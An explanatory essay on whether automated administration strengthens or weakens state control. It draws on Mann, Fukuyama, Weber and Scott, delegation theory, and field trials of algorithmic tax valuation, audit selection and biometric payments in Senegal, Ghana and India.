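# State capacity, bureaucratic delegation and AI: does automated administration strengthen or weaken state control?

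## State capacity, delegation and three kinds of control

Automated administration means official decisions that software makes or prepares, such as assessing a tax return, refusing a benefit or choosing a parcel for inspection. It is not new. The Canadian federal government's earliest AI systems date from 1994, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025). But software now does work that until recently needed a trained official. Some expect this to help governments see more and enforce more, while others expect ministers to lose track of how their own departments decide. Both could be right, because "control" can mean several things.

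Carer's allowance is a weekly British payment to people who look after someone severely disabled. Parliament set its conditions in the Social Security Contributions and Benefits Act 1992. In law, the Secretary of State decides each claim, but this minister will almost certainly never see it. The minister's department writes guidance, hires caseworkers and buys computer systems, and a caseworker checks the claimant's hours of care and earnings on a screen. Section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998 allows the decision to be made either by an officer acting under the minister's authority or by a computer "for whose operation such an officer is responsible", so the department may not need the caseworker.

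Every link in that chain is a delegation. A principal hands over a task, and a delegate acts on the principal's behalf, usually knowing more about the case and sometimes wanting something different. (Economists call the delegate an "agent", which is confusing now that the word also names a kind of AI system.)

The claim involves three kinds of control. *Reach* is how far the state can carry out decisions across society. It depends, for example, on whether the department knows what a claimant earns and can get money to the claimant or recover it. *Command* is how far elected leaders or rulers can make the administration do what they want, such as whether local offices apply a new earnings limit set by the minister, and how soon. *Accountability* is how far courts, legislatures, auditors and citizens can learn what the state did, demand reasons and force correction. A claimant who appeals against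 a refusal, for instance, needs somebody who can explain the decision.

The three kinds of control can move in opposite directions. Suppose the department connects its benefit system to payroll records and lets software stop the payment whenever earnings cross the limit. Reach rises, because the department catches every case and not just the ones a caseworker had time to check. Command rises too, because the minister can change one number and have it apply to every case overnight. But accountability falls if claimants get a letter with a result and no reasons, and the caseworker on the telephone can see only the same result. The courts may also object. Counsel's *Good decision making*, an article on automated benefit decisions, warns that a department unable to explain a decision will struggle to show that it considered equality as the law requires, and that too little human oversight may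 amount to an unlawful delegation of authority.

Command can also increase without any change in reach. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* describes two tools at the Administration for Children and Families, part of the US health department, that search for grants and job descriptions that conflict with the president's orders against diversity programmes. The tools let political leaders apply their preferences to files they would otherwise have had little time to read, but they don't help the agency find or serve more families.

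### What state capacity is, and what it is not

State capacity is a state's ability to know its population, collect taxes, deliver services, enforce rules and otherwise carry out its decisions. Reach is the kind of control closest to it, but a state also has little capacity if its officials ignore their ministers.

It is easy to confuse capacity with dictatorship. The sociologist Michael Mann (1984), in *The autonomous power of the state*, separated them by distinguishing two powers. Despotic power is the range of things a state elite can do without routine, institutionalised negotiation with groups in society. Infrastructural power is the capacity to penetrate society and put political decisions into effect throughout the territory. Mann's illustration is the Red Queen, who can have anybody's head off provided the person is standing in front of her, and who has trouble getting at anyone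 out of sight. A modern democracy is the reverse case. Its leaders cannot behead or expropriate their opponents, yet they can tax nearly everyone's income at source. Crossing the two powers gives four types of state:

| | Weak infrastructural power | Strong infrastructural power |
|---|---|---|
| **Weak despotic power** | Feudal: medieval European states | Bureaucratic: capitalist democracies |
| **Strong despotic power** | Imperial: Rome, Persia, ancient Egypt | Authoritarian: Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union, roughly |

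The qualifier "roughly" is needed because Mann thought the two dictatorships had probably traded some infrastructural power for despotic power, since neither mobilised its society in the Second World War as fully as Britain did. So capacity does not correspond to regime type, and increasing one kind of power may even reduce the other.

Despotic and infrastructural power are not independent in practice. Mann expected that a state with more infrastructural power would issue more binding rules and so be more likely to have despotic power over individuals and perhaps marginal groups, even where it stayed weak against powerful groups. Mann's examples of how officials intrude on everyday life included secret decisions about who is eligible for a benefit. *Mann, war, and cyberspace* (2018) goes further and argues that infrastructural power can serve despotic ends, especially in wartime. This is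 a real worry for automated administration, because a payroll link built to pay carers correctly would also help a government that wanted to cut off its critics.

Mann also argued that better techniques do not necessarily favour the state. Literacy, coinage and fast communication all extended what states could do, but the rest of society used them too. The same holds for recording and data analysis. In *Data science, artificial intelligence and the third wave of digital era governance*, Patrick Dunleavy and Margetts (2023) cite both police body cameras and the teenager's video that undermined the Minneapolis police's first account of George Floyd's death.

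Capacity also differs from the size of government. In *What Is Governance?*, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama (2013) found flaws in the most common measure, tax revenue as a share of the economy. A country may tax lightly because its voters prefer that. The United States, for example, showed in both world wars that it could collect far more than it does in peacetime. Governments can also waste revenue or get it from oil. Fukuyama defined governance as a government's ability to make and enforce rules and to deliver services, whether or not the government is democratic. He left democracy out of the definition so that researchers could test whether democracies govern better.

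### Autonomy, and why more of it is sometimes better

Fukuyama's framework has a second dimension, bureaucratic autonomy, which is relevant to command. A bureaucracy has more autonomy when its political principal issues fewer and more general mandates. For example, an agency told to buy an advanced fighter aircraft has much more discretion than one told to buy it from contractors in two particular congressional districts.

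Fukuyama proposed that the quality of government follows an inverted U as officials' autonomy rises. With no autonomy, detailed rules prevent officials from using their judgement. With complete autonomy, they set their own goals and nobody governs them. The best level of autonomy lies between these extremes and depends on capacity. It is lower where officials are untrained or corrupt, because tight rules then do more good than harm, and higher where they are competent professionals.

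Fukuyama's curves give a useful first guess about software. A rule written into code is about as detailed a mandate as a principal can issue, and the caseworker at the screen has no room to depart from it. If Fukuyama is right, coding the rules should help most in weak or corrupt administrations and do the most damage in good ones, where it replaces officials' good judgement. But the curves are a hypothesis that Fukuyama drew from historical cases. He placed countries on them by impression and admitted that the data to test them did not exist for most countries.

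Washington Monthly's *Fukuyama on Measuring Governance* (2013) reported that several scholars had criticised Fukuyama for ignoring the part private actors play in governing. Private actors play a large part in government software. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that contractors had helped to develop 72% of the fully deployed US federal AI uses for which agencies gave details of development.

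### Williams's objection

The public management scholar Martin Williams (2020) makes a more basic criticism in *Beyond State Capacity*. He argues that capacity refers to what a bureaucracy could implement if asked, which is often quite different from what it does implement, and that the term obscures the reasons for the difference.

One reason is that an organisation is made up of many people, who may not want to act together or may not know how. Much official work also passes through several people, and skill at one stage multiplies with skill at the others instead of adding to it. If a claim goes through four independent steps, each done correctly 90% of the time, and the final decision is sound only if all four are correct, about 66% of decisions will be sound. Replacing one step with flawless software raises that figure only to 73%.

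The other reason is that bureaucracies answer to several principals at once: the minister, the legislature, the auditors, the finance ministry and, less formally, the press and the people who use the service. These principals continue to compete over how officials carry out a policy after it becomes law, so there is often no single, stable goal against which to measure "ability to implement".

Williams would keep the concept of state capacity and thinks it serves well for comparing whole states over long periods. Problems arise when people apply it to a particular office or reform, which is the level at which governments buy software. Comparing what an office did before and after it started using a system gives better evidence than the system's accuracy in a vendor's test, which shows only what the system could do.

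### Weber's two claims

Much of this goes back to *Bureaucracy*, a chapter of *Economy and Society* by the German sociologist Max Weber. Weber described the modern office as a hierarchy with fixed areas of authority, staffed by trained, full-time officials who work from written files and apply general rules. In his account, an agency with the power to regulate a matter must do so through such rules and may not issue commands or grant favours case by case.

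Weber's first claim is that bureaucracy is technically the best way to administer anything. It is faster, more precise and more continuous than rule through notables or personal servants, so it is the strongest instrument available to whoever controls it. The features that make it strong also help other people check how it is used. Citizens can appeal up the same hierarchy that rulers use to send down orders, and courts can later read the files that officials keep as a record of their work.

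The second claim, by contrast, is that the political master, whether a monarch, a parliament or a whole people, faces the trained official as an amateur faces an expert. Officials know the files and the rules and can keep what they know secret, so a master who depends on them for information is badly placed to overrule them. In Fukuyama's examples of excessive autonomy, imperial Germany before the First World War and Japan before the Second had excellent bureaucracies, above all their armed services, which took over foreign policy from the political authorities.

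Both claims rest on expert knowledge, so a ruler cannot easily have the strength without the risk. Later scholars turned this problem into a formal theory of delegation. Software complicates the problem because some of the knowledge that caseworkers used to hold is now built into a system. A minister may then depend less on the caseworker but more on the expert who maintains the code.

### Four kinds of software

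Government software varies in how far anyone can trace a decision back to an instruction. With coded rules, the oldest kind, a programmer writes out the conditions ("if weekly earnings exceed the limit, stop payment"), and anyone who can read the code can follow the result step by step.

Predictive scores come from systems that learn patterns in past cases instead of applying rules that people wrote, a difference Dunleavy and Margetts stress. Each score is an estimate, such as the chance that a parcel contains contraband. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) describes several Canadian systems. The border agency scores the risk of low-value courier packages, and the employment department uses machine learning to find unemployment insurance cases in which a recalculation would change nothing.

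Language models are trained on very large amounts of text and can read and write prose. Governments mostly use them to summarise documents, draft letters and answer questions. Canada's telecommunications regulator used them to build a chatbot called CANChat, which several other departments have since adopted. Even when an official makes the decision, a summary affects what that official notices.

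AI agents plan and carry out several steps towards a goal with little human direction. An agent might request a missing document, check it against a register and issue the payment, choosing the order of the steps itself. Agents are the newest form of automated administration, but the United Arab Emirates already has a plan to use them for government work.

### How much governments use it

The United States publishes an unusually detailed count of its federal agencies' AI uses. Civilian agencies must report these uses to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal management for the president. In April 2026, OMB released its inventory for 2025, which listed 3,611 uses from 56 agencies (Government Executive, *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*, 2026).

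It is less clear how many of these uses are in operation. *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, gives 1,818 as deployed or in pilot. *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a website that rebuilds the list from OMB's data file, lists 1,040 as deployed and 440 as in pilot, a total of 1,480, or about two uses in five. The larger number includes 338 entries that the site does not place in any stage, so 1,480 is the safer figure.

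Estimates of the growth rate also differ. Government Executive compares the total with 1,757 uses in 2024 and gets a rise of 105%. Brookings gets 69%, which implies a 2024 total of roughly 2,100. Some of the increase comes from a change in reporting. FedScoop found that NASA went from 18 uses to 425, mostly by listing research projects it had previously left out. Even without NASA, the government added about 1,000 uses.

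The count excludes the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), agencies report common commercial products separately, in consolidated form. Yet an OMB official quoted by FedScoop said that more than three quarters of the largest agencies had each given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees. The count therefore barely reflects the most widespread use of AI in the US government.

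Agencies classed 445 of the uses as "high-impact", meaning that the system's output is the principal basis for a decision with serious consequences. This test is open to dispute, because a system that only advises an official may still determine the outcome of most cases. Brookings found that, for more than 85% of the high-impact uses already deployed, agencies had left out some of the risk information that OMB requires.

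The closest comparison is Canada, whose first federal register, from November 2025, lists 409 systems in 42 institutions. Das and colleagues found that 39% were in production, 44% were still in development, and 86% were for internal use by staff. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat left out AI embedded in low-risk commercial products, so neither country's total covers all use, and the two totals are not alike enough to rank the countries. Das and colleagues also found that entries rarely explain how staff learn to interpret a system's output or recognise its failures. Canadians can use the register to check whether a system exists, but it gives them little help in contesting the system's output. In its *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment* (2026), the Government of Canada promises a register that covers quality assurance, accountability and bias, with a second version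 due by the end of 2026.

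## Do algorithms help a state assess and collect?

Tax authorities have been quick to adopt this kind of software. The International Growth Centre's *Intelligent taxation and AI* reports that 80% of Commonwealth tax administrations surveyed were using AI-based processes or were close to doing so by the end of 2025. Tax authorities want the software to find more property and income, since a state can only tax what it knows about. Its results are unusually easy to check because several governments have let researchers run an old and a new method side by side.

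### Legibility and what it leaves out

The political scientist James Scott (1998), in *Seeing Like a State*, argued that states have to make a society legible before they can govern it. Legibility is how well records sort people, land and activity into categories that officials can read and act on. In 1849, for example, the Spanish governor of the Philippines ordered families to take surnames from a printed catalogue, because clerks could not tell apart the many people who shared a baptismal name. A land register makes fields legible by recording each plot's owner and area, so a clerk who has never visited the village can work out the tax.

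The register also leaves out some rights to the land. One family in the village may have the right to plough a field, while others may graze animals on the stubble after the harvest and anyone may gather fallen wood. The register records only one owner, and because the state enforces it, the other families may lose their rights in practice too.

Scott's best-known case is German forestry. From the late eighteenth century, foresters in Prussia and Saxony recorded woodland in tables by the timber it would yield, then planted single species in straight rows to suit the tables. The first generation of trees grew well, but later ones did badly because the foresters had cleared away the undergrowth, insects and fungi that kept the soil fertile but were not recorded in the tables.

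Scott used the Greek word *metis* for the practical local knowledge that standard categories miss. A ship's captain can cross an ocean using general rules of navigation, but hands over to a local pilot to enter a harbour. The pilot knows that harbour's currents and sandbars, but would be of little use in another harbour.

Scott did not think legibility was bad in itself, since vaccination and famine relief need it as much as taxation and conscription do. The disasters in his book, such as Soviet collectivisation, also required an authoritarian state and a society too weak to resist. Software can use only what somebody has recorded, so his argument implies that automated administration would extend the state's reach where the records contain most of what a decision depends on, and do badly where much of it is in officials' heads. Two trials in Senegal, both run with the national tax administration,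 let us compare these situations.

### Valuing property in Dakar

Senegal taxes property at 8.6% of the rent it earns or could earn in a year, with a lower rate on part of the value of owner-occupied homes. These rents are rarely written down. Officials in Dakar, the capital, found a contract for only 2.6% of rentals. Before the trial, about 15% of owners in the study areas were on the tax register and 9% were paying.

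When the government carried out its first digital property census, mostly between 2021 and 2023, Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr (2026), in *Discretion versus algorithms*, used it to compare ways of setting values. They randomly divided 94 neighbourhoods, containing over 41,600 properties, into two equal groups. In 47 neighbourhoods, officials asked occupants about the rent and used their own judgement if nobody could tell them or the answer seemed unrealistic. In the other 47, officials entered eighteen features visible from the street, such as the type of fence and the quality of the windows, and a formula produced the value without showing it to them. The formula was a regression:

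ln(value) = constant + β × ln(built area) + γ × floors + visible features + neighbourhood effect

Satellite images supplied the ground area of each building. The researchers also calculated a second set of values for these 47 neighbourhoods using a "pure rule", which leaves out the visible features and so needs nothing from the officials. (It still used a count of floors that professional assessors had made, but the main results held in a version without building height.)

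To check which valuations were more accurate, the researchers hired licensed assessors, whose daily fee is ten times that of the census officials. The assessors valued 4,916 properties, and the researchers used these values to fit the formulas. For 2,289 properties in the census neighbourhoods, they could compare the assessor's value with the one on the tax roll. The officials' average absolute error was about 8.5 million CFA francs. The formula with officials' entries cut this by 45%, to 4.7 million, and the pure rule cut it by 56%, to 3.7 million. The median property had an annual value of 5.6 million.

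The formulas may have just learnt to imitate the assessors, who supplied both the training data and the benchmark values. Knebelmann and colleagues repeated the comparison on properties kept out of the fitting, and the results barely changed. They also refitted the formulas to values from their own surveys of owners and tenants. These versions were much less precise but still outperformed the officials, although only the difference in median error was statistically significant. The formulas' advantage therefore probably does not depend on the assessors' habits, but its size might.

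The officials also undervalued nearly all property, and expensive property most of all, so owners of the most expensive buildings faced the lowest tax rates. The table shows the median tax bill as a share of the property's market rental value.

| Method | Cheapest fifth of properties | Most expensive fifth |
|---|---|---|
| What the tax code implies | 4.4% | 8.6% |
| Officials' judgement | 3.8% | 1.7% |
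| Formula with officials' entries | 6.7% | 5.2% |
| Pure rule | 5.4% | 6.6% |

Both formulas brought the top rate much closer to the law. But they also charged the cheapest fifth more than the law intends, because a formula that cannot see everything about a house tends to pull unusual houses towards the average. Officials were less likely to overvalue these properties, and they did better still when they met the owner or when the house was rented. This looks like Scott's local knowledge at work. Knebelmann and colleagues suggest that a government anxious not to overtax poor owners should keep officials' judgement for the bottom fifth and use the pure rule elsewhere. (It would presumably have to use the formula's own estimates to decide which houses those are.)

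A state can also make its assessments accountable by letting owners contest the formula. The Spanish Supreme Court did this in 2020, when it allowed individual inspections to override the values from the administration's formula.

The officials seem to have undervalued expensive properties mostly because they did not know what houses were worth, rather than because they were corrupt. When Knebelmann and colleagues showed them photographs of properties in an exercise where nobody could offer a bribe, they undervalued the expensive ones in the same way. Sympathy also seems to have played a part, since they valued the same property 31% lower if the description said that its owner was retired. The officials were temporary employees with four days' training, so the formula was compared with assessors who had little expertise.

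The formula with more inputs was more accurate than the pure rule in the researchers' tests. It did worse in the field because officials entered some features wrongly, above all the type of cladding, which had six options and took technical knowledge to identify. With the same formula, values based on officials' entries were off by 1.94 million francs more, on average, than values based on assessors' entries. This illustrates Williams's distinction between what an organisation could do and what it does, since a test on clean data would have led the government to buy the system that worked less well in practice.

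Total tax due was 8 billion francs in the neighbourhoods that relied on judgement, 10.7 billion under the formula with officials' entries and 13.8 billion under the pure rule. These are the amounts billed, and a different agency, the treasury, has to collect them. Owners shown hypothetical bills were about as willing to pay one from an algorithm as one from an official, which is encouraging but weaker evidence than actual payment.

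### Choosing which firms to audit

The second Senegalese trial used software for a harder task, choosing which firms to audit. A tax audit takes weeks of an inspector's time, so the administration can audit only a small share of firms and wants to pick those hiding the most. Before the trial, inspectors picked the cases themselves, without a fixed formula.

*Audit Selection Under Weak Fiscal Capacity* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and Sarr, 2018), a pre-registered study design, covered 317 full audits, in which a team visits the firm, and 798 short audits, which one inspector does from the office. Inspectors proposed their cases before they knew what the algorithm would choose. The researchers then ranked all firms by a risk score and took about as many from the top of the list as the inspectors had proposed. They chose another group of short audits at random.

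To build the score in *How to Target Enforcement at Scale?*, Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues (2022) first merged each firm's tax returns with third-party data, such as customs records and government payments to suppliers. They then calculated two kinds of warning sign. A discrepancy is a conflict between sources, such as a firm declaring lower sales than its customers report buying from it. An anomaly is a difference from similar firms, such as an unusually low profit margin, which may mean evasion or just a bad year. They gave each sign points according to its size, weighted discrepancies more heavily than anomalies, and added up the weighted points over four years. They chose the weights themselves because they had too few digital records of past audits to train a model properly and wanted inspectors to be able to understand the result.

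*Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025) found that inspectors selected audits better than an algorithm did. According to the paper's current abstract, the audits selected by the algorithm detected 47% less evasion than those selected by inspectors, were 17 percentage points less likely to take place, cost more relative to the evasion they found, and did not reduce corruption. A machine-learning model would have improved only moderately on the algorithm's score.

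The 47% figure needs some care because the estimate has changed a lot. The 2022 version reported the same rate of evasion, relative to firms' turnover, for both methods. Bachas and colleagues called that result preliminary because they had only part of the audit results and planned to replace it with better data. A later abstract by Brockmeyer again reported similar amounts of evasion for both. The first abstract of Bachas and colleagues' 2025 paper then put the shortfall at 89%, and the Centre for Economic Policy Research version still gives that figure.

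The lower number, 47%, is more recent and comes from the January 2026 *Reproducibility package for Algorithms And Bureaucrats*, by Brockmeyer, Bachas and colleagues. In a World Bank review also titled *Algorithms and Bureaucrats*, Reyes Retana and Smith (2026) reran the code on the original data and reproduced every table and figure in the main text, which is good evidence that the current results follow from the data and code. But neither the package nor the review explains why 89% became 47%. A few very large cases may be responsible, since the amount of evaded tax usually varies greatly between cases, but that is a guess. It seems safe to conclude that inspectors did better, but the size of their advantage is uncertain.

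The trial may also have missed some evasion that more willing inspectors would have found in the algorithm's cases. Inspectors carried out all the audits, and their spreadsheets marked the cases they had not chosen as "New methods". The trial did not change their pay or career incentives, so they could put less effort into cases they didn't believe in. They did open the algorithm's cases more slowly. In the 2022 data, this delay appeared at almost every size of firm, so the algorithm's tendency to select smaller firms does not fully explain it.

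This reluctance matters for the state's control over its inspectors as well as its reach over taxpayers. The head of the tax administration signed a guideline urging staff to work through their cases in the order given, but inspectors still favoured the cases they had chosen themselves. Software can let headquarters choose cases instead of inspectors, but inspectors still decide what to do with the list.

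Other evidence, however, suggests that the inspectors have real expertise. In the 2022 results, the score was more likely than the inspectors to uncover evasion at firms with third-party data, but less likely at firms without it. Such data covered only about 28% of taxpayers. For the rest, the score relied mostly on the firms' own reports, while an inspector who specialises in a sector or district might know which businesses are busier than their returns suggest.

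A trial in the Indian state of Gujarat supports the idea that inspectors have this kind of knowledge. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (*The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, 2018) worked with the state's environmental regulator, which inspects factories for pollution. They doubled the inspection rate for a randomly chosen group of plants but required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly, and the random visits found fewer extreme polluters than the visits the regulator targeted itself.

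Duflo and colleagues then estimated a model of how the regulator chose which plants to inspect. When free to choose, it inspected half the plants less than once a year, but might inspect those it expected to pollute most ten times. They calculated that the inspections it chose cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections would. Taking away the regulator's discretion therefore loses some of this reduction, and a replacement has to make up the loss before it brings any net benefit. Because the comparison was with random inspections, it does not show that inspectors would beat a good risk score.

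### Finding taxpayers in Ghana

The software discussed so far replaced a judgement, whereas in Ghana it helped tax collectors find properties. In the average district there, only 27% of properties have a number on a named street, and fewer than half of the property tax bills that local governments print reach the owner. *Technology and Tax Capacity* (Dzansi, Jensen and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment with one local government, which gave a random half of its tax collectors a tablet with a map showing where each property was. All the collectors had bills of similar average value and were told to collect as much money as possible.

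Collectors with tablets delivered 27% more bills and collected 103% more tax, which works out to about 60% more tax per bill delivered (2.03 ÷ 1.27 ≈ 1.6). The tablet had no information about who could pay, and Dzansi and colleagues found no sign that the technology made taxpayers more willing to pay or more afraid not to. They argue that collectors spent less time lost and used the hours they saved on repeat visits and longer conversations, learnt which households had money and understood the tax, and went back to those households.

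Dzansi and colleagues estimated how much this mattered using a model of how collectors divide their time. It predicted that revenue would rise 77% when collectors could rearrange their work and 46% when they could not. The model explains only part of the 103% rise, so the split is rough. Still, the tablet seems to have extended the state's reach largely by giving officials time to acquire local knowledge that a formula lacks. A government that had used the same map to replace collectors with posted bills would have lost this benefit.

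The collectors may also have used their knowledge for their own gain. Dzansi and colleagues found that bribes, if anything, rose in the areas with tablets. The International Growth Centre's *The promise and pitfall of technology*, an earlier account of the same trial, reports suggestive evidence that the extra bribes came mainly from the poorest quarter of households. Wealthier households became about 12 percentage points more likely to make a formal tax payment, while poorer ones showed no detectable change. If this is right, the state collected more tax but had, if anything, less control over its own collectors, and poor households bore the cost. Revenue totals would not show the rise in bribes, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence on revenue.

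### Paying and identifying people in India

A state also needs reach to distribute money. The Indian state of Andhra Pradesh used to pay pensions and public works wages through local officials, who could invent recipients or keep part of the money. It then introduced smartcards, which linked recipients' fingerprints to bank accounts and let local operators pay them after a fingerprint check. For *Building State Capacity*, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2016) persuaded the government to randomise the order in which subdistricts with a combined population of about 19 million received the system.

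Recipients on the works scheme got their money faster and more predictably. Their earnings from the scheme rose by about a quarter, while government spending on it did not change. Leakage, the gap between what the government paid out and what households reported receiving, fell by roughly two fifths. The cards did not reduce access to either programme.

Two features of the scheme probably helped. The government changed who delivered the money when it changed the technology, so the results cannot all be credited to fingerprints. It also did not make the cards compulsory in practice. After two years, only about half of payments used them, and people whose card or fingerprint failed could usually still be paid the old way.

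The state of Jharkhand was stricter and began to require a fingerprint match against Aadhaar, India's national biometric identity number, before a household could collect its subsidised grain from a ration shop. The same three economists studied this change in *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (2020), again with a randomised rollout, covering about 15 million people. At first, the requirement did not measurably reduce leakage. Dealers could still divert grain by giving a genuine customer less than the full ration, because the fingerprint check did not verify how much grain the customer received. Roughly one household in four had no linked identity number at the start, and these households received about a tenth less food by value.

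Later, the government began using the machines' records to work out how much grain each dealer should still have in stock, and cut new deliveries accordingly. Leakage fell substantially, but households also received less food, because many dealers no longer had the grain shown in the records and passed the shortage on to customers. Muralidharan and colleagues estimated that 1.5 to 2 million legitimate recipients lost access at some point during the reform, and mainly blamed how the government managed the transition.

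Jharkhand's government could monitor its dealers better, which gave it more command over them, but it failed to get food to people it had already decided to feed. It is therefore hard to say simply that the state's reach grew or shrank. Unless somebody checks, a wrongly excluded household counts as a saving in the government's accounts, so the error is easy to mistake for success. The economists found it because they surveyed households instead of relying on the transaction records.

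### When algorithms win

The Senegalese results look contradictory, but the disagreement goes away if we write down where each method's errors come from. Suppose an official and a formula both estimate the same thing, such as what a house would rent for, and we compare their average squared errors. The formula has the records. The official has the records plus anything they can see or hear. Then define four quantities:

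- K is the value of the official's extra knowledge, meaning how much it would reduce the error of somebody who used it perfectly.
- H is the error that real officials add through ignorance, haste, favouritism or bribes.
- M is the error that a real formula adds because its designers had too few past cases, or misleading ones, to learn from.
- D is the error from wrong entries in the data.

The formula has to do without K and suffers from M and D, while the official has K but suffers from H. So, roughly, the formula is more accurate when

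H > K + M + D.

(It is only rough because bad entries and a bad formula can interact.) Improving the software reduces M, but may do nothing about K.

M depends above all on whether anyone can observe the true value. In Dakar, the researchers could pay assessors to value a representative sample of houses. A tax administration learns about evasion only at the firms it audits, and an audit may miss some of it. Inspectors picked those firms because they looked suspicious, so a model trained on these cases may predict evasion poorly at other firms. The usual remedy is to audit some firms at random, which costs money and, as in Gujarat, wastes some visits.

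Statistical methods can also help. In *Refining Public Policies with Machine Learning*, Battaglini, Guiso and colleagues designed an algorithm for Italian tax data and estimated that replacing the least promising tenth of audits with its choices would raise detected evasion by as much as 38%. They used past audits, so they avoided the problem of inspectors who are reluctant to pursue the selected cases. But the estimate makes the Senegalese result look less general. Italy had returns and audits for all its sole proprietors, and under the proposal the people who already choose audits would still choose nine tenths of them.

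Customs is in some ways an easier case, since opening a container often settles what is in it. The International Growth Centre reports that a risk algorithm in Paraguay raised the share of inspected shipments with fraud from 18% to 73% while cutting full inspections by around 70%. The higher hit rate partly reflects inspecting less. For every 100 inspections under the old system, which found 18 cases of fraud, the new system would do about 30 and find about 22. Total fraud detected therefore rises by about a fifth, and most of the benefit is time saved for inspectors and honest importers.

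The inequality also assumes that the formula estimates what the state needs to know. In one Indian state, according to the International Growth Centre, machine learning identified "ghost firms", which exist only to sell false invoices, quite accurately, but collections did not rise significantly. The model predicted proxies that were not always violations officials could legally act on, and the auditors lacked the time and resources to follow up. Ecuador's tax authority had more success by simply writing to firms that had bought invoices from known ghost firms. The firms it contacted paid back $20.6 million within three months.

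Governments often have no idea how much their officials know, and vendors have little reason to find out. Before buying a system, an agency can measure K by comparing the cases its officials choose with a random sample, as the Gujarat trial did. If the officials do no better than chance, the agency has little to lose by automating the choice. If they do three times better, a new system has to perform very well to be worth buying, and the agency might do better to buy the equivalent of Ghana's tablets.

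D is the easiest to overlook because it does not show up in a test on clean data. It also changes once people know which inputs count. Scott describes how France, after the Revolution, taxed houses by their number of doors and windows, which an assessor could count from the street. People responded by building houses with fewer openings, and lived with less light and air. Dakar's pure rule is harder to game because it uses location and built area, and few owners will demolish a floor to save on tax. An audit score that flags low profit margins is easier to game, since firms fill in their own returns.

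## How competence affects political control of officials

Senegal's tax inspectors favoured the audits they had chosen themselves, despite their chief's instructions. Political scientists and economists have long studied this as a problem of delegation. Most of their models assume that officials can carry out whatever they decide to do, so the only difficulty is getting them to make the right decision. But officials also make mistakes, and how many they make affects how far anyone can control them. If software reduces mistakes, as it did in Dakar's property valuations, it could strengthen control over officials as well as extend the state's reach.

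### Why principals delegate and what they risk

A legislature cannot assess every tax return, and a minister has neither the time nor the training to inspect factories, so both delegate to officials. They must then pay salaries, supervise the officials and accept some decisions that they would not have made themselves. *Abdication or Delegation?*, McCubbins's essay on the US Congress, argues that principals lose out through such decisions when the delegate can act without asking first and wants something different, and the principal has no effective way to check or reverse the result.

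Checking is hard partly because the delegate knows things that the principal does not (hidden information), such as the local knowledge of Senegal's tax inspectors. The principal may also see a result but not what the delegate did to produce it (hidden action). If an audit finds nothing, for example, headquarters cannot easily tell whether the firm was honest or the inspector was lazy.

Neither would matter much if the two parties wanted the same thing. Their aims can differ even when no one is corrupt, as when the Dakar officials sympathized with retired owners.

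In *Learning from Oversight*, Lupia and McCubbins (1994) contrast two views of delegation. Some scholars have concluded that expert officials will always mislead legislators, so delegating a power amounts to giving it up. Others think oversight is enough to prevent this. McCubbins explains in his essay that he and Lupia think delegation can work if either the principal can tell helpful actions from harmful ones, perhaps by learning from others, or the delegate has some reason to take the principal's interests into account.

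### Procedures, oversight and allies

Legislatures can control an agency before it decides anything. McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast argued that a legislature can steer an agency by setting its procedures, even without telling it what to decide. The US Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, for example, makes agencies announce that they are considering an issue, take comments and link their decision to the evidence. This makes it hard for an agency to surprise Congress with a finished policy, and people who stand to lose from the policy have time to complain.

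The burden of proof can matter even more. Under a 1938 law, an American drug company has to prove that a new medicine is safe and effective before selling it. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, as first written, made the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) prove that a chemical was hazardous before regulating it. McCubbins reports that few new drugs reached the market compared with other countries, while the EPA had been unable to regulate any of about 50,000 chemicals, apart from those posing an imminent risk. Software can also assign the burden of proof. For example, a benefit system can stop a payment until the claimant proves entitlement, or continue the payment until an official proves the claimant is not entitled.

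Procedures do not always help the groups a legislature meant to help. *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy* examined a reform of the fees that Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, pays doctors. During the public comment process, the agency responded more to doctors who expected to lose money than to those the reform was supposed to benefit. Congress may still have influenced the agency, but apparently not through the comment process.

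McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, divide oversight after the event into police patrols and fire alarms. In a police patrol, overseers look for misconduct themselves, for instance by auditing a sample of files. With a fire alarm, they wait for affected people, interest groups or journalists to complain. Politicians have good reason to prefer fire alarms, because they spend less time on agencies that are behaving well, learn which problems their constituents care about, and can take credit for fixing them. But fire alarms depend on people outside government noticing a problem and knowing where to report it, and complaint channels can fail.

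Politicians also actively monitor officials rather than only waiting. *Keeping tabs on the executive* (2023) found that Congress oversees the executive much more often, and in more ways, than scholars had assumed.

A third tool is to choose a delegate who already shares the principal's views. In simple models, the principal always does best by picking the official whose views are closest, a result called the ally principle. Jo (2010), in *The Ally Principle and Bureaucratic Structure*, pointed out that Congress usually delegates to an institution whose members disagree among themselves. Once the model includes that internal structure, the principal is often better off delegating to someone who is not an ally. This is an example of a wider problem. Bendor and Meirowitz (2004), in *Spatial Models of Delegation*, found that few delegation models had gone beyond a shared set of basic assumptions,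 so scholars had a poor idea of which results depended on them.

### Formal and real authority

All these tools depend on the principal being able to use the power to overrule, not just having it. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Real authority tends to go to whoever has the information.

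In one model of delegation, a principal and a delegate each try to find out which of several projects is best. If the principal succeeds, she picks the project she prefers. If only the delegate succeeds, he recommends a project and the principal approves it. She does so because the delegate's favourite is usually at least acceptable to her, while choosing without information could be disastrous.

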